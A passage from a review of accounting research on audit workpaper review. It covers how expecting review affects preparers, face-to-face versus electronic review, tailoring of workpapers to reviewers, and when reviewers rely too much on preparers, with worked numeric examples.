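Asking the senior for reassurance may not help, and reopening the file is a better check. Ballou describes a 1989 study in which Moeckel and Plumlee tested auditors' memory of workpapers they had already reviewed. The auditors sometimes confused their own inferences with evidence they had seen, and they were often as confident in these mistaken memories as in accurate ones. A senior who sincerely remembers seeing an invoice may only have inferred that it existed.

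Familiarity with a task may make overconfidence worse. In *Coaching Today's Auditors*, seniors with more months in auditing or more general reviewing experience found more errors. But seniors who had previously reviewed a search for unrecorded liabilities found fewer errors than those who had not, after controlling for other experience. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible reason. The result is tentative because the researchers did not assign the seniors' experience and had not set out to test this question.

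### Errors that come to light after review

Junior auditors may later notice some of the many errors that reviewers miss. They often reopen approved workpapers, for example to answer a question or tidy the file for storage, and they know their own work in detail. But reporting an error at that point can hurt their appraisals and embarrass the supervisor who approved the work.

Gold and colleagues studied this situation with more than 190 auditors, recruited through six audit firms in Germany. In the experiment, an auditor discovers an error after the detailed review but before the client publishes its accounts. The error strongly suggests that the accounts contain a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to a reader), and the team still has time to correct it. The researchers varied whether the auditor or a colleague had made the error, whether it was mechanical or conceptual,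 and whether the office treated mistakes as something to learn from or to punish.

Auditors were more willing to report a colleague's error in an open office than in one that blamed people, but the office climate did not change their willingness to report their own errors. They were more willing to report their own errors than a colleague's only in the blaming office.

Both effects held for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. An office that becomes more tolerant of mistakes may therefore get more reports of wrong sums but no more reports of faulty reasoning. The experiment measured what auditors said they would do in a hypothetical case, and they may be less willing to report an error in a real workpaper that their own supervisor has signed.

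## Do preparers work harder when they know they will be reviewed?

In one experiment, preparers who expected to discuss their work with a reviewer face to face took longer over it and reached better judgments, while those who expected an electronic review behaved much like those who expected no review. In most other experiments, expecting a review also changed how auditors worked, but some of the change was extra caution or extra writing. One recent study found no significant change.

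Experiments with seeded errors leave this benefit out, because the researchers decide how many errors the file contains. Suppose a preparer who expects no review would make ten errors, and a reviewer finds half the errors in any file. If expecting review leads the preparer to avoid two errors, eight reach the reviewer, who finds four. Review has then prevented or caught six of the ten errors, or 60%, while a seeded-error experiment would put the figure at 50%.

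### Why accountability should help, and when it should not

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's work to someone else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued in the 1980s that people want the approval and respect of those they answer to. A preparer who knows the reviewer's opinion can seek approval by agreeing with it, but one who doesn't has to prepare for any objection. *Evaluation apprehension* (Bagley, 2007), a dissertation on auditors' anxiety about evaluation, describes how such people criticise their own reasoning in advance, consider the evidence from several sides and pay particular attention to whatever does not fit.

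For example, a staff auditor might conclude that one of the client's large customers will pay what it owes. If the manager is likely to ask how the auditor knows, the auditor has a reason to check whether the customer has paid anything since year-end.

Psychologists have tested accountability in many settings. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) reviewed when accountability improves judgment and concluded that the simple answers are inadequate.

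One condition for accountability to a reviewer to prevent a mistake is that the mistake comes from a lack of effort. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing audit judgment with accountability*, separated biases caused by too little effort from biases caused by the data people work with. Accountability can reduce an effort-related bias by making it worth the trouble to think harder. It should do little about a data-related bias, because it does not change what people know, what they remember or what information they have.

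In the dissertation behind this work, Kennedy tested one effort-related bias, the recency effect, and one data-related bias, the "curse of knowledge", which is the difficulty of setting aside something one already knows. For instance, an auditor who knows that a company later collapsed tends to overestimate how easily others could have predicted the collapse.

In Kennedy's experiment, MBA students showed a recency effect, which disappeared when they had to justify their judgments. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or practising auditors. Both results fit Kennedy's framework. However, the auditors showed no recency effect even without accountability, so the experiment could not show whether accountability removes the effect in the group Kennedy most wanted to understand.

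Kennedy suggested that auditors carry over habits from jobs where someone always checks their work. Messier and Tubbs found that more experienced auditors showed less recency, which is consistent with this, though experience could also help in other ways. If Kennedy is right, experiments will tend to understate how much review improves preparers' work. An auditor who has answered review notes for years may keep checking carefully even after a researcher promises anonymity. The difference between the groups then reflects only the effect of expecting one more review, not the effect of working in a firm where review is routine.

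The difficulty of the task matters too. Bagley describes an experiment in which Tan and Kao (1999) gave auditors an easy task about audit procedures and a hard one about financial ratios. Accountability made no significant difference on the easy task, where extra effort could improve little. On the hard task, it helped auditors who had both the relevant knowledge and strong problem-solving ability and, according to Bagley, those who were weak in both. Cloyd (1997) likewise found that accountability improved performance on a difficult tax research task regardless of what participants already knew.

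Somebody doing tax research can look up a rule they don't know, so effort can supply the missing knowledge. This is why these results seem to conflict with the idea that effort cannot replace knowledge. Looking something up is harder when one has no reason to suspect it. A preparer who has never audited a bank may work late on the file and still not realise that a figure is odd.

### What changes when auditors expect a review

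In *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Accountability on Auditors' Judgments*, Johnson and Kaplan (1991) asked professional auditors to assess the risk that each of 20 inventory items had become obsolete. The researchers told one group that someone would review their judgments and ask for an explanation, and told the other group that their judgments were anonymous. The accountable auditors agreed with each other more closely. They also showed more self-insight, meaning that they described more accurately how they had used the evidence.

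Neither measure shows that the accountable auditors were more accurate. Both could rise if auditors switched to a simple, easily defended rule, such as rating every item by how long ago the client last sold one. Auditors who all used that rule would agree with each other and could describe exactly what they had done, even if they had stopped considering whether a new product was about to replace the item.

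Johnson and Kaplan's experiment also changed several things at once. Its accountable auditors had to write down their reasons, expected a review, and expected to defend their decisions in a small group (Hegazy and Kamareldawla, 2024, *The impact of audit review and related accountability on auditor performance*). Any one of these might have produced the effect alone. A published comment by Peecher and others tried to clarify what accountability and justification each mean, and suggested methods for later studies.

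Koonce, Anderson and Marchant (1995), in *Justification of Decisions in Auditing*, studied what auditors write when they plan an audit. They varied whether auditors expected a review, and whether the auditors received evidence that supported their expectations, evidence that conflicted with them, or no evidence. Hegazy and Kamareldawla report that auditors who expected a review wrote more justifications for their decisions than other auditors did, but of the same types.

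The auditors who received conflicting evidence or none gave more justifications than those who received supporting evidence, and auditors with conflicting evidence were more likely to mention it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a memo's length whether the preparer faced a harder problem or only expected someone to read the memo.

A preparer who worked on last year's audit brings expectations to this year's, and may better remember evidence that fits them. Tan (1995), in *Effects of expectations, prior involvement, and review awareness on memory*, tested whether knowing about a coming review weakens this tendency. Auditors assessed a client's current financial condition, and Tan measured their memory for different types of evidence. In Hegazy and Kamareldawla's summary, awareness of review reduced the effect of earlier involvement and improved the decision process. Bagley adds that auditors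 accountable to a superior assessed the client's viability better.

Libby and Trotman found that reviewers tend to recall evidence against a preparer's conclusion. Tan's result suggests that expecting a review can lead preparers to consider some contrary evidence themselves before they commit to a conclusion. This is more useful than a longer memo, because a reviewer can weigh contrary evidence only if it is in the file.

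In *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) asked auditors to judge how large an error must be to count as material, and compared four strengths of accountability. In the weakest condition, the auditors were anonymous. In the second, a reviewer could link them to their work. In the third, they also had to justify their judgments, and in the strongest, they would receive explicit feedback.

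Auditors who had to justify their judgments or expected feedback made more conservative judgments, which also varied less, than auditors who were anonymous or knew only that they would be reviewed. Expecting to explain their work or get feedback on it therefore seems to have affected their judgments more than just knowing it would be reviewed. If a reviewer signs off without asking questions, preparers may over time come to expect very little from review.

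### A study that found no significant effect

Hegazy and Kamareldawla studied how expecting a review affected 50 audit seniors at an internationally affiliated firm in Egypt. The researchers told 24 of the seniors that partners would evaluate their judgments and might call them in to explain. These seniors put their names on their booklets, while the other 26 stayed anonymous. Everyone rated five weaknesses in a real client's controls and the fraud risk in eight misstatements, and chose the type of audit report that each misstatement called for.

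The seniors who expected a review felt much more responsible for their judgments, averaging 7.2 on a ten-point scale against 3.4 in the anonymous group. But the two groups' answers did not differ significantly from each other on any item. There were hints that the reviewed group judged the control weaknesses better. Its ratings differed significantly from an expert's on two of the five items, while the anonymous group's differed significantly from the expert's on all five. The anonymous group did slightly better on fraud risk, where its ratings did not differ significantly from the expert's on four of the eight items, compared with three for the reviewed group.

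Hegazy and Kamareldawla suggest that weak enforcement in Egypt leaves auditors with little to fear from poor work, but the study could not test this because it had no comparison group in another country. They also point out that seniors do not normally decide what kind of report to issue. The small sample is another likely reason for the result. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations or more. That is large for an effect of instructions, so the experiment is better evidence against a dramatic benefit than against a modest one.

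Who the reviewer is may also matter. In some countries two firms audit a company jointly. Hegazy and Kamareldawla summarise a study by Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), which found that auditors who expected a review by a partner in their own firm were more sceptical about whether a company could stay in business than those who expected a review by a partner from the other firm or no review. This may be because a partner in their own firm can affect their promotion.

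### Face-to-face and electronic review

Most early experiments compared auditors who expected a review with auditors who expected to stay anonymous. On a real audit, preparers almost always expect a review, so a more practical question is which kind of review gets the best work out of them. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) compared preparers who expected a face-to-face review, preparers who expected an electronic one, and a control group that expected none, on a task about whether a client could stay in business.

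Preparers who expected to meet the reviewer made higher-quality judgments than those who expected an electronic review or no review. They felt more accountable, cared more about doing the audit effectively, and were less likely to let the previous year's workpapers influence them. But they also worked less efficiently and took longer. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally did not differ from those who expected no review.

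Brazel and colleagues interpreted the results with the heuristic-systematic model from psychology. In this model, people rely on mental shortcuts until they want more confidence than a shortcut can give, then work through the evidence. One easy shortcut for a preparer is to update last year's memo and move on if the client survived last year and the numbers look similar. A preparer who expects the manager to ask in person what has changed needs a better answer than the old memo can provide.

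The prospect of electronic review did little to improve the work beforehand, although the reviewer may still find errors. The reviewer then starts with a weaker file, and Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel, in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, found that reviewers working electronically did not make up for its weaker documentation.

It is less certain why a meeting helped. In a face-to-face review, the reviewer can see the preparer, can ask a follow-up question at once, and may remember at appraisal time that the preparer had no answer. The preparer also needs to have answers ready, whereas email allows time to find them. Brazel and colleagues did not include a video call, which would keep the immediate questions without putting the two people in the same room. Auditors in 2004 may also have taken electronic review less seriously because they had less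 practice with it than auditors do now. The question matters more today because remote and hybrid work is expected to last, according to WSCPA's *How interactive dynamics in audit workpaper reviews drive quality and growth*, an article from a professional body.

Payne, Ramsay and Bamber (2010), in *The Effect of Alternative Types of Review on Auditors' Procedures and Performance*, examined where preparers put their effort. Auditors worked through a programme of tests on accounts receivable (the money customers owe the client), using a file that contained a warning sign of fraud. Hegazy and Kamareldawla report that the auditors who expected an interactive review afterwards examined the evidence more thoroughly and were better at identifying the warning sign.

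This result suggests that a meeting improves more than the presentation of the work. A preparer can complete every step of an audit programme and produce a tidy file without asking whether the answers make sense together. Someone who expects to discuss the work has more reason to ask, because a good reviewer will probably raise that question.

### Is it effort, caution or fear of questions?

Better judgments, longer hours and more written reasons all suggest that preparers work harder when they expect review. But people can also respond to accountability by choosing the answer that is easiest to defend. In auditing, that is usually the cautious answer, since a partner is more likely to criticise a junior for missing a problem than for raising an unnecessary concern.

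Several experiments found that auditors were more cautious when they expected a review. In a 1992 study that Bagley describes, Lord told auditors that a senior partner would review their work, although no partner did. Those auditors were less likely to accept a questionable accounting treatment. Accountable auditors also made more conservative judgments about fraud in Hoffman and Patton (1997) and about materiality in a study by DeZoort and colleagues. But the Egyptian seniors who expected a review rated four of the five control weaknesses as slightly less risky than the anonymous seniors did, and Stefaniak (2009) found that reminding auditors of a review after the audit did not make them more conservative.

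Researchers can mistake caution for better judgment if the only client in their experiment is in trouble. In the invented example below, auditors estimate the chance that each of two companies will fail.

| Auditors | Troubled company | Healthy company |
|---|---|---|
| Expert estimate | 70% | 20% |
| Expecting no review | 50% | 40% |
| Expecting review, more effort | 65% | 25% |
| Expecting review, more caution | 65% | 55% |

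If auditors assessed only the troubled company, the careful ones and the merely cautious ones would look equally good. Including the healthy company distinguishes them, because effort lowers the estimate towards the expert's and caution raises it. Studies of fraud warnings that do not count false alarms also cannot tell careful auditors from cautious ones.

Caution alone does not easily explain why Brazel and colleagues' face-to-face group relied less on last year's workpapers, or why Tan's auditors were less influenced by their earlier involvement. In both cases, the auditors changed how they used the evidence as well as which answer they gave. Tan and Kao's results also fit greater effort better than caution, since a cautious auditor could be cautious on an easy task too.

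Fear might still produce the effort. Bagley studied evaluation apprehension, the anxiety people feel when they know someone will judge them. In earlier psychology experiments, people under evaluation often did better on simple tasks and worse on complex ones, apparently because worry distracted them. Bagley therefore expected anxious auditors to do worse on a complex task.

The 136 auditors in Bagley's experiment had no accountability, one source of accountability or several. They did an easy task about audit procedures and a hard one about financial ratios, and answered questions about their feelings after each. Auditors with several sources were significantly more anxious than the others, but those with one source were no more anxious than those with none. The extra anxiety did not measurably affect performance on either task.

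This experiment suggests that fear does not explain the benefits of review, because the more frightened auditors did not work differently. One reviewer also did not seem to be enough to frighten them, although earlier studies had found benefits with one reviewer. The Egyptian study also suggests that discomfort is not enough to improve an audit judgment, since its seniors felt far more responsible but gave much the same answers.

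Preparers may work harder because they expect questions, even if they don't fear them. For example, a preparer might calmly predict that the manager will ask about a late payment, and look into it. This explanation fits the results of DeZoort and colleagues, where having to justify a judgment or receive feedback mattered more than review alone, and of Brazel and colleagues, where a meeting mattered more than electronic comments. Duh, Lin and Liao (2016), in *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance*, similarly reason that accountability is less immediate by email. None of these experiments isolated the expectation of questions, so this explanation is the most plausible one but is not established.

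The effect of review may depend on what preparers have to justify. Under outcome accountability, people answer only for the result, while process accountability requires them to justify how they reached it. Duh and colleagues summarise psychological research in which process accountability led people to gather and use information more systematically, while outcome accountability could lead them to look for support for the answer they wanted. In auditing, Phang and Fargher (2019) studied how auditors judge events that occur after year-end, when an earlier commitment can bias them. Hegazy and Kamareldawla report that asking auditors to justify their process reduced this bias more than asking them to justify their decision.

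Regulators mostly judge auditors by outcomes. Peecher, Solomon and Trotman (2013), in *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors*, argue that auditors face penalties more than rewards, and that these depend mainly on how the audit turned out. A manager can partly offset this focus on outcomes by asking how a preparer reached a conclusion.

### What accountability costs

The most obvious drawback of face-to-face review is the extra time it takes. In Brazel and colleagues' experiment, preparers who expected a face-to-face review produced better work but took longer, and the meeting also takes up the reviewer's time. The extra time is most worthwhile for hard judgments, especially when preparers may be tempted to copy last year's answer. For simple procedures, Tan and Kao's results suggest that a firm would get slower work with little benefit.

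Conservatism also has drawbacks. Suppose an auditor samples from $20 million of customer debts. A common formula for the sample size multiplies the total by a confidence factor, which is 3 for 95% confidence when the auditor expects no errors, and divides by the largest misstatement the auditor can tolerate. If that is $500,000, the auditor tests 20,000,000 × 3 / 500,000 = 120 items. If a more cautious auditor lowers it to $400,000, the sample rises to 150 items, which is 25% more work. The extra testing may be worthwhile, but the auditor should choose it because the client is risky, not because a lower number is easier to defend. Caution about the final opinion can do more harm, since an unjustified warning may frighten a client's lenders.

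Surplus documentation takes up the reviewer's time as well as the preparer's. The extra justifications in Koonce and colleagues' experiment were of the same types as the ones auditors wrote anyway, so a reviewer might have to read more without learning much more. Extra text can also hide the one sentence that needs attention. In a 1997 study by Glover, accountable auditors also wrote more notes, which Hegazy and Kamareldawla take as a sign of greater effort.

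Glover mainly studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken people's response to relevant ones. For example, an auditor who has good reason to suspect fraud may become less suspicious after reading several harmless details about the client's offices and history. Duh and colleagues list dilution among the harmful effects of accountability, saying that accountable auditors read too much into irrelevant information. Hegazy and Kamareldawla, however, report that accountability had no significant effect on dilution in Glover's experiment. On either account, the accountable auditors' extra effort did not help them ignore irrelevant facts.

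## Do preparers tailor their work to persuade the reviewer?

Auditors readily admit that they tailor files for their reviewers. In experiments, auditors who know their reviewer's opinion also tend to move their judgments towards it, at least when the task leaves room for interpretation. Reviewers discount a plainly slanted memo, but on real audits they seem to notice little of the tailoring.

In most experiments on how expecting a review affects preparers, the preparers did not know the reviewer's opinions. But on a real audit, a staff auditor who has worked with the same manager for two years knows which explanations the manager tends to believe and how the manager likes a page to look.

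### A workpaper as a persuasive message

*The Audit Review Process* (Rich, Solomon and Trotman, 1997) describes review as a form of persuasion. The preparer wants the reviewer to accept that the work is complete and the conclusion sound, preferably with few review notes and a good appraisal. Preparers pursue these aims mainly through the workpaper, which they stylize for the reviewer.

Reviewers know that preparers tailor their work because they used to be preparers. In the persuasion account, they learn to discount what they read. For example, a manager may notice that one senior presents every test as a success, and read that senior's files more warily than those of a colleague who reports doubts. Discounting works only if the reviewer knows roughly how slanted the file is. Otherwise, the reviewer may discount too little and accept weak conclusions, or discount too much and send back sound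 work.

Each reviewer is also a preparer for the next level. After approving the staff auditor's work, the senior has to convince the manager, who later has to convince the partner, so a slight slant at each level can add up.

Suppose a staff auditor records 16 reasons to think that the client's customers will pay and 16 reasons to doubt it. The senior writes a memo to the manager that keeps half of the reassuring points and a quarter of the worrying ones, which leaves 8 against 4. The manager summarises the memo for the partner in the same way, which leaves 4 against 1. If the partner corrects for the manager's slant but forgets about the senior's, the evidence still seems to favour the client by two to one, even though the original evidence was evenly balanced.

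### From layout to evidence

Some tailoring is harmless. If a manager likes to see the conclusion at the top of the page, putting it there saves time without hiding anything.

A preparer's choice of emphasis can mislead a reviewer. For example, a preparer might describe a customer's good payment history in the first paragraph and mention in a footnote that the customer lost a contract. A careful reviewer can still find the footnote, but a hurried one may miss it. If the preparer leaves the lost contract out, even careful reading won't reveal it.

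Tailoring can also start before the preparer writes anything. A senior who knows that the manager cares mostly about inventory may test inventory thoroughly and rush through customer debts. Another may stop looking once the evidence supports what the manager expects. The workpaper can then be an accurate record of lopsided testing, which makes this kind of tailoring especially hard to detect.

Auditors report tailoring their work to the reviewer. In *Audit Review*, Gibbins and Trotman (2002) asked audit managers to describe their behavior on actual audits. The managers' tailoring for partners was pervasive and affected both the work they did and how they documented it. In *A field based analysis of audit workpaper review*, by Fargher, Mayorga and Trotman (2005), seniors and managers believed that reviewers differed substantially in what they focused on, and adapted both the presentation and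 the content of their workpapers accordingly.

Neither result shows that tailoring made the audits worse. A partner may be right to worry about inventory, and the manager's extra work there may improve the audit. Any harm depends on what other work the manager neglects and on whether the partner's worries match the client's real risks.

Reviewers may encourage tailoring through their review notes. For *Perspectives about audit review notes*, Kindy and Udeh surveyed 56 auditors, who said the notes they received were mostly about reviewer preferences and stylization. A junior who gets more comments on the reviewer's tastes than on the evidence will probably conclude that the tastes matter more.

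### When the preparer knows the reviewer's opinion

In a 1996 experiment by Buchman, Tetlock and Reed, auditors chose an audit opinion for a client that faced a lawsuit. Those who answered to the client and knew what it wanted chose an unqualified opinion, which expresses no reservations about the accounts. Those who answered to a partner they knew preferred a qualified opinion, which expresses a reservation, chose a qualified one. *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (Duh, Chang and Chen, 2007) describes this study and several like it.

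An auditor might defer to a partner about the wording of an opinion and still assess the evidence independently. *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (Peecher, 1996) tested whether a reviewer's preferences affect the assessment. Auditors judged how likely it was that a client's explanation accounted for an unexpected change that raised its income. One group's reviewer wanted them to save time by using the client's insights, a second group's asked for objectivity, and a third group's asked for scepticism. Every auditor made this judgment for both a client with high integrity and a client with low integrity.

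Auditors with the trusting reviewer found the high-integrity client's explanation more plausible than the other two groups did. When the client had low integrity, auditors with the sceptical reviewer were no more doubtful than the others. Auditors may be wary of a dubious client whatever their reviewer thinks. Duh and colleagues caution that seeing both clients may have drawn the auditors' attention to the difference in integrity.

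A reviewer's opinion can also affect what preparers look for. Peecher (1994), in *Consequentiality, justification and auditors' decision processes*, ran one experiment with students and another with auditors who had two to seven years of experience. How widely participants searched for other explanations depended jointly on the reviewer's preferences, cues about the client, and whether the task required a list of alternatives.

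The same combination affected how much participants relied on the "congruence heuristic". People who use this shortcut ask questions whose answer would be yes if their favoured explanation were true, without considering whether it would also be yes under other explanations. For example, to test whether cheaper supplies raised a client's profit margin, an auditor might ask whether the supplier gave discounts this year. If the supplier gives discounts every year, the answer will be yes even if the explanation is wrong.

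Turner (2001) directly measured how auditors searched for evidence on whether a client's customers would pay. According to Duh and colleagues, auditors with a trusting reviewer examined fewer pieces of evidence than auditors with a sceptical one, and more often limited their search to evidence suggested by the client's explanation. Auditors who did not know their reviewer's opinion generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical. If that holds on real audits, a manager who trusts the client can get a wider search by not telling the auditors.

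### A test with two different tasks

Duh and colleagues wanted to know whether a reviewer's opinion affects every kind of audit work. They recruited 136 auditors with an average of 1.8 years of experience from a large firm in Taiwan and gave each of them one of two tasks.

In one task, a semiconductor company's profit margin had risen sharply. Management attributed the rise to a change in the mix of products sold and improvements in process technology. This task was loosely structured because there were many possible explanations and no fixed way to choose between them. The other task was a more structured test of the company's controls over purchasing. The price on 2 of 32 purchase orders did not match the invoice, and management said the supplier had raised its prices after the company placed the orders.

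The main comparison involved 82 of the auditors. They believed that their manager would review their judgments, ask them to explain those judgments at a meeting, and give them an evaluation that affected their promotion and pay. One group read that the manager found the client credible, disliked excessive hours and had an 80% chance of accepting the client's explanation. Another read that the manager doubted the client and had a 10% chance of accepting the explanation. A third group's manager asked them to weigh the evidence objectively.

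The auditors rated how likely the client's explanation was to be right, from 0 to 100, before and after they learned the manager's attitude. The table shows the average ratings.

| Manager's attitude | Profit margin: before | After | Change | Purchasing: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 62.5 | 70.0 | +7.5 | 72.0 | 65.3 | −6.7 |
| Objective | 67.3 | 64.6 | −2.7 | 70.6 | 62.5 | −8.1 |
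| Sceptical | 73.1 | 64.6 | −8.5 | 68.0 | 59.3 | −8.7 |

The changes on the profit margin task differed significantly between the groups and followed the manager's attitude. All three groups became more doubtful on the purchasing task, by similar amounts. The difference between the two tasks was also significant among auditors with a trusting manager.

The changes in ratings make the effect look more certain than it is. Each group had only 11 to 16 people. On the profit margin, the auditors with a trusting manager happened to start with the lowest ratings, and those with a sceptical manager started with the highest. Extreme first ratings tend to move back towards the middle anyway, which could have brought the two groups together but would not have made them change places, as they did. Even so, their final ratings differed significantly only after the researchers adjusted for the starting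 points.

The manager's attitude may also have come across less clearly in the purchasing task, which would be a simpler explanation for the result than the structure of the task. When auditors rated how much they thought the manager trusted the client, on a seven-point scale, their ratings of the trusting and sceptical managers differed by 1.3 points on the profit-margin task but only 0.9 on the purchasing task.

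The researchers had to make the hints fairly blunt. When they tried Peecher's original wording in a pilot test, auditors did not perceive a significant difference between the managers. The results therefore apply more to a manager who makes their opinion obvious than to one who drops an occasional remark.

Firms have some reason for comfort if only loosely structured work is vulnerable, but that work includes some of the most consequential judgments in an audit, such as whether a company can stay in business. Duh and colleagues point out that auditors follow up an analytical review with other tests and tend to be conservative in using its results. However, further tests may not settle judgments like these.

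### Learning the partner's opinion early

A preparer who agrees with a partner may be pretending, or may have come to see the evidence differently. Psychologists have found that once people lean towards one option, they read new information as more favourable to it than it is. They call this "predecisional distortion" because it happens before the person has decided.

Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, found that both groups substantially distorted information to favour the answer they already leaned towards, though auditors did so significantly less. Telling people they would have to account for their decisions reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople but not at all among auditors. The prospect of review may therefore do little to reduce this bias in auditors.

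A partner's opinion can lead an auditor to favor one answer before evaluating the evidence. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, gave auditors evidence about whether a client could stay in business. Some learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it early rated individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their overall judgments were also closer to it.

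Both groups had the same reason to please the partner, so a wish to agree does not explain the difference between them. The auditors who heard the partner's view early seem to have read the evidence differently. This is harder to correct than flattery, because a preparer who is only being polite might admit a doubt if the manager asked in private, but one who has distorted the evidence may not have any doubts. The slant can also enter the notes on each piece of evidence, which later reviewers will use to check the conclusion.

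The experiment shows that auditors' agreement with the partner is weaker confirmation when they have heard the partner's opinion early. In terms of the earlier arithmetic on averaging, hearing that opinion makes the preparer's errors more strongly correlated with the partner's. The experiment does not show that agreeing with the partner made the auditors less accurate, since experienced partners may often be right.

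In a second experiment, Wilks examined whether auditors anticipate this effect. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but they did not expect more agreement when subordinates heard the supervisor's view earlier. A partner who made the same mistake would discount a subordinate's agreement equally in both cases, which is too little when the partner spoke first.

Wilks was responding to a shift towards real-time review, in which supervisors comment while the work is under way. The team can then still fix what the reviewer finds. A partner can keep much of this advantage by saying early which risks need testing but not what the tests are likely to show.

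### How the form of a memo affects both people

Auditors often explain an important judgment in a memo, and firms can choose the memo's form. *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (Agoglia, Kida and Hanno, 2003) compared three forms. In a supporting memo, the preparer argues for the conclusion. In a balanced memo, the preparer covers the evidence on both sides. In a component memo, the preparer breaks the task into parts and gives the important positive and negative evidence on each.

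The auditors assessed a client's control environment, which includes management's attitude and the board's oversight. The researchers based the case on a real company that had suffered a fraud. Auditors who could write the component memo without restrictions were more confident than the other two groups that the control environment would prevent fraud, even though that memo requires negative evidence on every part.

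Further analysis suggested that this was because the component memo led auditors to attend to a larger share of the evidence about the company, most of which was positive. If a company has 20 strengths and 10 weaknesses, an auditor who goes through it part by part may write down two strengths for every weakness and be reassured, even though the weaknesses may matter far more. For example, a written code of conduct and regular training will not prevent a fraud if the chief executive can override the controls.

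A firm could require memos to include equal numbers of strengths and weaknesses, but that might make a sound company look doubtful. The experiment used only one company, where fraud had occurred, so it cannot show which form of memo works best across a firm's clients.

The memo's form also affected the reviewers' judgments. A template can therefore bias the preparer and the reviewer in the same direction even if the preparer is not trying to persuade anyone.

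Deliberate persuasion takes skill. In *The joint influence of accountability and preparers' tacit managerial knowledge*, Premila (2005) examined how preparers' tacit managerial knowledge, the practical know-how about handling work and people that nobody teaches formally, affected their performance and stylization. The preparers answered to a reviewer whose preferences were similar to or different from their own. The thesis also examined whether the effects of this know-how depended on the preparers' technical knowledge and the complexity of the task.

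The same researcher also wrote about this subject with Tan (Shankar and Tan, 2006). *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development* cites that paper as evidence that tacit knowledge improves auditors' performance on tasks that involve dealing with other people. This skill helps a firm when a preparer uses it to explain sound work clearly. But it could also make weak work look sound, so a reviewer should be careful about treating a well-judged memo as evidence of thorough testing.

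### Do reviewers see through it?

Reviewers can recognise a slanted memo when the slant is visible in the text. In an experiment reported in *Are Reviewers' Judgements Influenced by Memo Structure and Conclusions Documented* (Tan and Yip-Ow, 2001), auditors each reviewed a memo in which the preparer concluded either that a client's major customer would pay or that it would not. Some memos were neutral, while others emphasised the evidence for the preparer's conclusion and played down the evidence against it. Reviewers relied less on the conclusion when the memo was slanted.

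The persuasion account predicts this discounting, which gives preparers a reason not to overstate their case. The result does not show that reviewers discounted by the right amount. It also does not show how they would respond if the preparer had never collected some of the evidence, since nothing in the written work would make them suspicious.

Reviewers also have to work out where a tailored file is likely to be weak. Suppose a senior knows that the manager checks conclusions closely but seldom reads the supporting schedules. The senior may then polish the conclusions and leave errors in the schedules. A manager who suspects this should read the schedules more closely than usual, though doing so goes against habit.

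Tan and Trotman (2003), in *Reviewers' responses to anticipated stylization attempts by preparers of audit workpapers*, varied whether the preparer had put more emphasis on conclusion errors or on documentation errors, and measured how well reviewers of different ranks detected both. The reviewers' performance depended on the combination of the preparer's emphasis, the reviewer's rank and how sensitive the reviewer was to stylization.

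Reviewers' mental templates, the patterns they have learned to look for, sometimes helped them respond to the preparer's tailoring and sometimes hindered them. This complicates the findings on rank, because a manager may be better than a senior at finding a certain kind of error in a file that researchers wrote without a particular reviewer in mind, but lose that advantage when a preparer has tailored the file to managers.

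In the field, reviewers seem less alert to tailoring. Gibbins and Trotman found that tailoring by managers for partners was pervasive, but found only weak evidence that managers were aware of preparers tailoring files for them. Fargher and colleagues found the same contrast among seniors and managers in the public sector, with strong evidence that auditors tailored their own files but weaker awareness among them that others did it for them.

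The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. Managers might tailor more than the seniors below them, because they know the partners better and have more to gain. In Fargher and colleagues' study, seniors and managers did differ significantly in how much they responded to their reviewers' preferences. But both ranks reported tailoring, so managers are unlikely to have noticed little of it simply because seniors did none.

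Another explanation is that successful tailoring is hard for the reviewer to detect. A manager who likes short memos and gets a short memo has no reason to think that the senior would have written a longer one for someone else. Reviewers in the laboratory could notice that the memos were slanted, but a file that matches a reviewer's preferences may just look like good work.

These field results depend on what auditors reported about their own behaviour and noticed in others. Peecher (2002), in *A Discussion of “Audit Review”*, observed that Gibbins and Trotman studied what auditors think influences review quality, which may differ from what actually influences it. Auditors may also find it easier to remember tailoring their own files than to guess why a colleague wrote one in a certain way. A firm could check how well managers spot tailoring by asking a senior which parts of a file they had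 tailored for the manager, then asking the manager to identify those parts.

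## When do reviewers rely too much on the preparer?

Reviewers are most at risk of relying too much on a preparer when what they know about the person changes how they read the work. In one experiment, average managers rated memos higher when they knew a well-regarded senior had written them. In another, reviewers who heard that a preparer liked or disliked someone at the client moved closer to the preparer's figure, although auditors generally believe such feelings can bias people. But on a complex task, reviewers who knew the preparer caught more wrong conclusions than those who did not.

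Preparers can win a reviewer's trust through stylization, but a reviewer can also trust too much when the file is perfectly honest.

### Justified reliance and over-reliance

Reviewers have to rely on preparers to some extent, because redoing every test would take about as much effort as the original work. The PCAOB's supervision standard also allows lighter supervision of more skilled people. Reviewers rely too much on the preparer when they give the preparer's conclusion more weight than the evidence in the file warrants.

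Suppose a strong senior reaches the wrong conclusion in 5% of files and a weaker senior in 20%. A manager reads a file on customers' debts and notices a warning sign, such as a large customer that has stopped paying for no stated reason. Suppose also that such a sign appears in 60% of files with a wrong conclusion and 10% of files with a right one. The table applies these rates to 1,000 files from each senior.

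| | Strong senior | Weaker senior |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a wrong conclusion | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong conclusion and warning sign | 30 | 120 |
| Right conclusion and warning sign | 95 | 80 |
| Chance of a wrong conclusion, given the sign | 24% | 60% |

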